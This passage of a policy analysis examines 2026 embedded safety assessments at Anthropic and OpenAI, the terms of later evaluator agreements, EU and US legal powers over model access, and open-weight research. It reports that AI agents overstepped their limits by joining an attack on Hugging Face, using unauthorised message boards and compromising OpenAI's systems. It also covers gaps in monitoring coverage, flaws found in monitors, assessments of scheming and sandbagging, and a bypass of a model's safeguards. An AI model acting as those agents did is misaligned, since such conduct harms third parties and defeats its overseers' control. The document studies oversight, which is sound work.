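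Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and told METR how they used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but METR didn't need their approval for the report as a whole.

Remote testers can learn a lot about a model this way, but they know the company's safeguards mainly from what the company tells them. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper for the AI governance research institute GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main reason to work inside the company. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date. Charnock also led the paper that proposed the access levels AL1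 to AL3.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

He found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them, including one serious bug within 24 hours. METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. METR also described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed that flaw, which is the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps.

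One person working for three weeks can show that flaws exist but not how many remain, and Rein examined only part of the system. Anthropic also had no published obligation to act on what he found. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix something, and that the two sides had only tentative plans for a second visit. Developers who can choose when to invite inspectors may invite them mainly when they expect favourable findings.

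### Six days at OpenAI

The second inspection investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, joined them under contract to METR. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August, so they had six days in all. METR published the results on 26 August.

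The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded two things that OpenAI has described publicly: agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated the incident, or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

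The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask OpenAI's staff to extract data for them. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, whom METR describes as forthcoming. The main model was unavailable because OpenAI had locked it away.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the agents that did the most harm, but not to learn how typical they were, because an agent that heard about the attack and stayed out of it would be less likely to appear in the results.

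METR pointed out this kind of gap in its second draft. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which included any agent whose transcript showed contact with the main message board during the test. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The larger set is a much better basis for METR's estimate that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack.

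The extra visits also corrected mistakes. METR had assumed that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of one of their projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If the inspection had ended on 31 July as planned, METR might have published a wrong account of how the agents organised themselves.

The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, so it used its copy of the message board to check whether anything was missing. It picked 100 messages at random and looked in its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts lacked small pieces, so it estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

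Even if the team had traced all 100 sampled messages, agents it never saw could still have written up to about 3% of all messages. Other inspectors could use this check whenever they have two sets of records about the same events, but it would fail if the custodian had removed the same material from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence of redaction.

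The team's copy of the board contained only the entries that began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages, which were 1.2 million of about 20 million. The team examined the other 18.8 million with the help of an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, and OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct this. The team estimated the times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

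Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read all the material in six days. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because about 5% of the agents under investigation were copies of it. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR did find ordinary errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the team could check properly.

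### Thirty excerpts and a redaction statement

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers of the public version therefore have a harder time judging the agents' motives for themselves, because the exact wording can matter and METR was sometimes unsure what an excerpt meant.

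METR and OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could give a general description of the investigation's scope and terms, and that OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

This statement is useful because it comes from people who know what was removed. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR mention it, METR could have changed the statement, and readers would have noticed. One redaction that METR notes concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. That information might help explain the attack, although the training was outside the agreed scope.

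METR also admits it knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stands by its substantive claims, and I see no reason to doubt them, but no contract would remove the incentive to soften criticism when an inspector needs the company's permission to return.

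The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July and the reasons they gave in their private reasoning. It doesn't show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training led to it. OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR's work, but METR didn't see it before publication and doesn't vouch for it.

### A second team in the same building

While this investigation was going on, METR and Redwood were running a separate pilot at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, which was more direct access than the incident team had.

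OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. They also said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a report by CNBC.

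The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, so the system could not monitor the other 6% to 25%. The range is wide given that the evaluators could read the code, and the unmonitored traffic would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it monitors everything its agents do.

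The results will go out of date quickly. The evaluators tested the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

| | METR at Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | One person from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
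| How long | Three weeks in March | Six days in July and August | 21 July to 11 August |
| What they could see | Parts of the monitoring and security systems, with staff to answer questions | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board, nine researchers | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff |
| What was off limits | Systems outside the chosen parts | Direct access to infrastructure, the main model, events after 13 July | Taking the OpenAI-issued devices off the premises |
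| Who paid | METR's policy is to take no fee | No fee, about $400,000 in free credits | METR's policy is to take no fee |
| Who could redact | Anthropic, for sensitive information | OpenAI, with a public statement by METR | OpenAI, without independent disclosure |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like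 access".

Anthropic's terms are much better than those of the three exercises in the table. An evaluator with ongoing access could check whether Anthropic had fixed a flaw and whether the fix still worked six months later, which nobody has yet done at OpenAI. But Amodei was describing inspections that had not yet taken place. In November, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as one that Anthropic had said it would set up. Until evaluators have worked under these terms and published a report, the promise is evidence of Anthropic's intentions but not of the quality of its safeguards.

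### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues try to work out what an embedded assessment should involve. They break the design into seven questions:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation for now |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, whether models behave as intended | At least these three |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
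| How long should an assessment last? | A fixed time, a flexible time, continuously | Continuously |
| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
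| What should evaluators publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | No formal route, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board |

Their standard for access is that evaluators should be able to see what the company's own risk assessors, or its senior alignment researchers, can see, including internal messaging channels. The company should normally grant requests for further information, and if it refuses one, it should give the evaluator a specific reason. That rule seems particularly valuable because the most important improvement in the Hugging Face investigation came from a request for data that nobody had thought of when the work began.

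To keep evaluators from taking trade secrets to a rival, Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, logs of what evaluators open, bans on removing copies, and rules about who keeps their notes. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to leak secrets than an employee who is free to move to a competitor.

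They are more worried about rules that let the developer control the evaluators' notes or block unexpected lines of inquiry. A company can justify both as security measures. Evaluators also need protection from lawsuits over testing they agreed on with the company, because otherwise they may avoid the tests most likely to find something.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the final say over their published reports. The developer could correct factual errors and redact a narrow range of sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out, and why it rejected the rest. The Hugging Face report met this standard fairly well in disclosing its limits, but OpenAI's right to redact was much too broad, and the monitoring pilot fell well short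 of the standard.

One option in the paper, which the recommendations leave out, is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also make the public record useless as a guide to safety, because companies would publish the good reports and block the bad ones.

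Continuous assessment has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a US banking regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with assets of more than $500 billion. But few organisations can assess AI companies this way, and evaluators who spend years in the same office as the people they assess may start to adopt their views. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. With rotation, new people have to learn the company's systems, so outside review seems more practical while there are so few evaluators.

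Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that lets evaluators document its failures might similarly help someone to sue it, a risk that a rival avoids by refusing all inspections. Better contracts can reduce this problem with voluntary assessments but not eliminate it.

### OpenAI's agreements in November

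On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

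| Assessor | Extent | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves the staff it talks to and can withhold information for several reasons |
| METR | One large training run at first | Whether the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | OpenAI selects the run, and the two sides agree on access |
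| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Work alongside training runs | Using models' internals to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the largest assignment. If all six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days, compared with no more than 18 in the Hugging Face investigation. They will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, a newsletter that covers AI, Apollo will assess four claims:

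1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims are negative, so Apollo Research could disprove any of them with one clear example but can't prove them. Its success should depend on how thoroughly it could search. Apollo has argued that testing only the finished model isn't enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly pursuing another aim. It wants outside assessors to examine checkpoints, training environments, the model's rewards and training examples, and the developer's response to warning signs.

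OpenAI has promised to give Apollo checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and the behaviours its monitors flagged, which covers much of that list. But the quoted terms don't specifically mention training environments or rewards, which are the most direct evidence for the first claim. Inspectors could see from a task and its scoring whether the model got points for cheating. The value of Apollo's verdict could therefore depend on whether "relevant training data" includes environments and rewards.

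METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected and sample the run's checkpoints, training records and monitoring results. This could reveal problems that OpenAI's tests missed, but only in that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. ITPro counts a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have agreed to it only provisionally and haven't settled its scope.

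Transluce will assess the tests themselves, which is useful because a model can pass a poor evaluation for the wrong reasons. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. It resembles the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, and it means that the public could read about flaws in tests of a released model but hear nothing about a more dangerous internal one.

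Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection, and outsiders should not treat it as an independent check on OpenAI's claims. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI's staff debug training runs, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. As thezvi notes, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

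### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Several AI safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio network NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

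Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI provides a list of employees whom the assessors may talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to question staff partly to learn where staff see gaps in the company's safety systems. Employees may be less open about those gaps if OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

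Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But confirming a statement independently often requires documents or messages, and access to those is also restricted. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, a category that could cover almost anything inside an AI company.

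OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms give Apollo important protection and are better than those of the summer pilot, but readers may still be unable to check a conclusion if the evidence for it is redacted.

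Some of the critics have their own conflicts with OpenAI. Mother Jones, which objects that OpenAI approves team members and decides which staff they can talk to, discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also condemned the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's promise. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed the three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They have reason to resent the company, but they also saw these negotiations from the inside. The dismissals may also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

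OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

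OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard. GovAI's paper is only a proposal, and it acknowledges that messaging channels are hard to open up because they mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans. But neither is a good explanation for the gap between the promise and the agreements. OpenAI did not need an industry standard to know that an employee can message a colleague without asking the legal department first. It could also have opened only the channels in which its safety teams discuss monitoring and incidents.

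The narrow scope of the four assessments may matter more than Slack. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo could find that a monitoring system works well, and OpenAI might still release a model that the system had flagged. To detect that, an assessor would have to read the documents behind the company's decisions and talk to the people involved.

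A second Transluce assessment may partly address this. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin it in early 2027. It would involve about eight weeks of work, cover more models, and include information on how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release them.

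## Legal powers to demand or restrict access

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed voluntarily to all of the embedded assessments in 2026, but a law can make such assessments mandatory. A government can also use the law to restrict access to a model, as the US did in June 2026 with a model Anthropic had released three days earlier.

### The European Commission's power to inspect

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to examine general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, reproduced on the legal website SpringLex, the Commission can begin by requesting the documentation that a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.

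If that isn't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (broadly, dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU), particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

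A provider that refuses can be fined. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), followed on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As well as interfaces and source code, the Commission can demand access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and the model's internal state while it runs, including the ability to change that state. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. OpenAI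 promised its assessors roughly the same access but didn't deliver it in its November agreements.

The rules also cover custodians that cooperate slowly. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed for the system, and the provider may not impose constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. Such terms would have helped the newspapers' experts who lost many hours to disruptions in OpenAI's training-data room.

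The regulation doesn't settle whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission specifies the conditions, so the Commission could send its experts to a terminal on the provider's premises. This would usually be better than taking a copy, because a copy in Brussels would need protection as strong as the original's. The rules require experts to maintain "appropriate security protocols" but don't set a security level.

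The Commission can make a provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This conflicts with the advice in earlier sections to log everything. Switching off logging helps keep the test questions secret from the developer, but without any record, nobody could keep a running total of the data leaving the facility. The two sides could solve this with a meter that counts outgoing bytes without recording what the inspectors typed.

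The Commission may also struggle to find experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule counts against the organisations with the most experience of inspecting frontier models, which gained much of it under agreements with developers. Providers can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

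If an evaluation leads towards a fine, the accused company can see the documents in the Commission's file, some of which may contain another company's secrets. Only named outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted versions, and the Commission can require them to do so on its premises. Any of them who goes to work for the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission. US courts adopted much the same solution for source code.

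The Code of Practice is voluntary, and its call for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators applies only to companies that sign it. The Commission's power to inspect applies whether or not a company has signed.

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

No US federal law gives inspectors a comparable right to examine frontier models. Illinois has come closest among the states with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit.

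The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. They apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the law covers any company whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the company has no office there. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee and enforce the law.

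The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the risks of models the developer uses internally. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

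This could fill a gap in OpenAI's November agreements. But an auditor can do much of this work with documents and interviews, without examining a model in depth. The developer also hires the auditor, and a developer whose framework has weak requirements could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord and the June order

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

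Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently, and a board committee that receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the wording. None of the four commitments specifies what the outside assessor may see or requires anyone to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single test method. A company could probably satisfy the Accord with an assessment as narrow as the summer pilot at OpenAI. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

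An executive order from 2 June 2026 offers the government an early look at certain models. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has three parts:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses them to decide which are "covered frontier models".
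2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day maximum contains about 21 working days, just over the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for their two lower access levels. The order doesn't specify whether the government gets an interface, an office at the company or a copy of the weights, but it does require terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, the risk from insiders and how the government may use the model.

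The details are in a separate framework that the government has kept confidential. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials discussed the rules with the main AI companies at the White House in early August. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. Some of the tests may need to stay secret, but the government could disclose what kind of access it gets without revealing how to pass the tests.

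### The Fable 5 directive

The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately,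 so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

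On 26 June, the government let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the tests. After this episode, other developers may doubt that the government's preview is entirely voluntary.

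The directive was a blunt way to control a dangerous model because it treated inspectors like other users. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the letter's wording, its foreign staff would have needed a US licence to test the model again, even to check whether the flaw was serious.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. The EU's new rules come closer to that. The Commission can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. The provider can then at least dispute whether it broke the rule.

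| Arrangement | Binding? | What it provides | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its weights | Evaluations since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | No, companies choose to sign | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | In use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | A yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 2028 |
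| White House Accord | No | An outside auditor or evaluator for each signatory | Signed in September 2026 |
| June executive order | No | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Since June 2026, details confidential |
| Fable 5 directive | Yes, while in force | No access for foreigners without a licence | 12 to 30 June 2026 |

### When inspection counts as an export

US export law can treat examining a file the same way as receiving a copy. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a rule of the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), technology or software is "released" through "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals controlled technology or source code. A developer may therefore still need a licence even if the inspection takes place in California and the inspector leaves with nothing.

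It is fairly clear that a British inspector who reads controlled source code on a developer's screen has received a release under US export rules. Model weights are harder to classify. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a specific control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 it announced that it planned to rescind the rule and, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, told its officials not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury observes that this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the policy as one of non-enforcement.

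The export control on model weights excluded models whose weights were already widely available, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A developer could therefore need permission to show a closed model's weights to one foreign inspector, even though anyone could study an open model without it.

Much may depend on the word "reveals". An inspection seems to reveal no weights if the inspector's program runs on them and she sees only a score, but it arguably does if she records enough activations to calculate them. A sealed enclave or a strict limit on what information can leave could therefore make an inspection easier to defend legally as well as safer. The rule also covers causing a release through "access information", such as a decryption key, so lawyers would need to look carefully at the earlier suggestion to split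 a key among holders in several countries.

The Fable 5 directive went further, because it restricted people who could only send prompts and read answers. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat such access as a release. The export bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. The letter also didn't identify which controlled items the models were supposed to be "technology" for, although the legal definition requires this.

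Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers. The government ended the immediate problem by withdrawing the controls, but did not concede that its reading of the law was wrong.

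Under a similar letter today, US law could forbid a US developer to give any foreigner access to a model without a licence, while the Commission's experts demanded access under threat of a fine. The only reason this conflict didn't arise in June is that the Commission's power to evaluate models didn't begin until August. The Commission could appoint American experts, but their report to Brussels would have to leave out anything that US law controls. It would be better for the US to exempt approved inspectors in advance, as it did on 26 June for Anthropic's foreign employees and some of its partners.

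## What inspection cannot replace

All the inspections described so far need permission from the developer, a court or a government. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can study the model without asking. Supporters of open weights argue that this lets people find flaws, defend themselves and compete with large companies in ways that a few approved inspectors can't match. Inspection can serve some of these purposes much better than others.

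### Replication and the number of examiners

An outsider who doubts a published result about an open model can download the same weights and rerun the experiment. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US industry group, told the NTIA that available weights let people independently examine whether a model is fit for a purpose and what weaknesses it has. The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites this comment when it lists the drawbacks of restriction.

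Outsiders can check some of the best evidence on inspection. The sandbagging game and *AuditBench* relied mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, so a sceptic with enough hardware could train similar models and test whether fine-tuning exposes sandbagging. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the attack on Hugging Face in this way, because OpenAI has restricted access to the main model.

EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open models, argued to the NTIA that open weights let far more people investigate safety than the small number of researchers at AI companies, and let them try a wider range of methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. It also puts downloads of OpenAI's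 open model gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. Most people who download it are probably not examining it closely, but if one download in a thousand led to a serious study, there would be over 3,000 studies a month.

A shared public facility could offer some of this. A government could buy 300 H100 chips for about $7.5 million, enough to run ten copies of the 2 TB example model. If each team needed its own copy for 20 working days, the facility could admit about 120 teams a year. Teams that only recorded activations could share a copy, so the real number might be several times higher. Two teams could use a hash to confirm that they had tested the same file, then reach their conclusions separately. That would be real replication, provided the developer didn't choose the teams. The facility would still exclude curious students who would never apply.

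Researchers can also work on a comparable open model, which is good enough for many general questions about how language models behave. Findings sometimes carry over to closed models. For example, attacks that researchers computed on an open model also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But studying an open model such as Llama won't reveal a hidden trigger that somebody has planted in a particular closed model.

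### Research that a custodian would refuse

Casper and colleagues say that people's ability to use and adapt open models "without centralized control" is key to the models' benefits. This freedom matters most when a study might embarrass the custodian or look dangerous. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises one such study from October 2026 in its list of publications, *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

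Because the weights are public, Z.ai could not have vetoed the experiment or its publication. A tester working under OpenAI's 2025 terms would have needed the company's approval to publish. A cautious custodian might well have refused the test. Yet the result is useful to browser maintainers because it shows how dangerous it can be to delay delivering a finished fix.

A right of appeal would help. The custodian would have to give a reason for refusing a proposal, and a panel it didn't appoint would decide the appeal by a deadline, much as a judge settled disputes over OpenAI's training data. But researchers might wait 30 days for permission to run a test that takes an afternoon on an open model, and some would give up before applying. Some refusals would be right, though. A panel could stop an outsider from testing whether a model can improve a virus, which is impossible once the weights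 are public.

### Defenders in the middle of an attack

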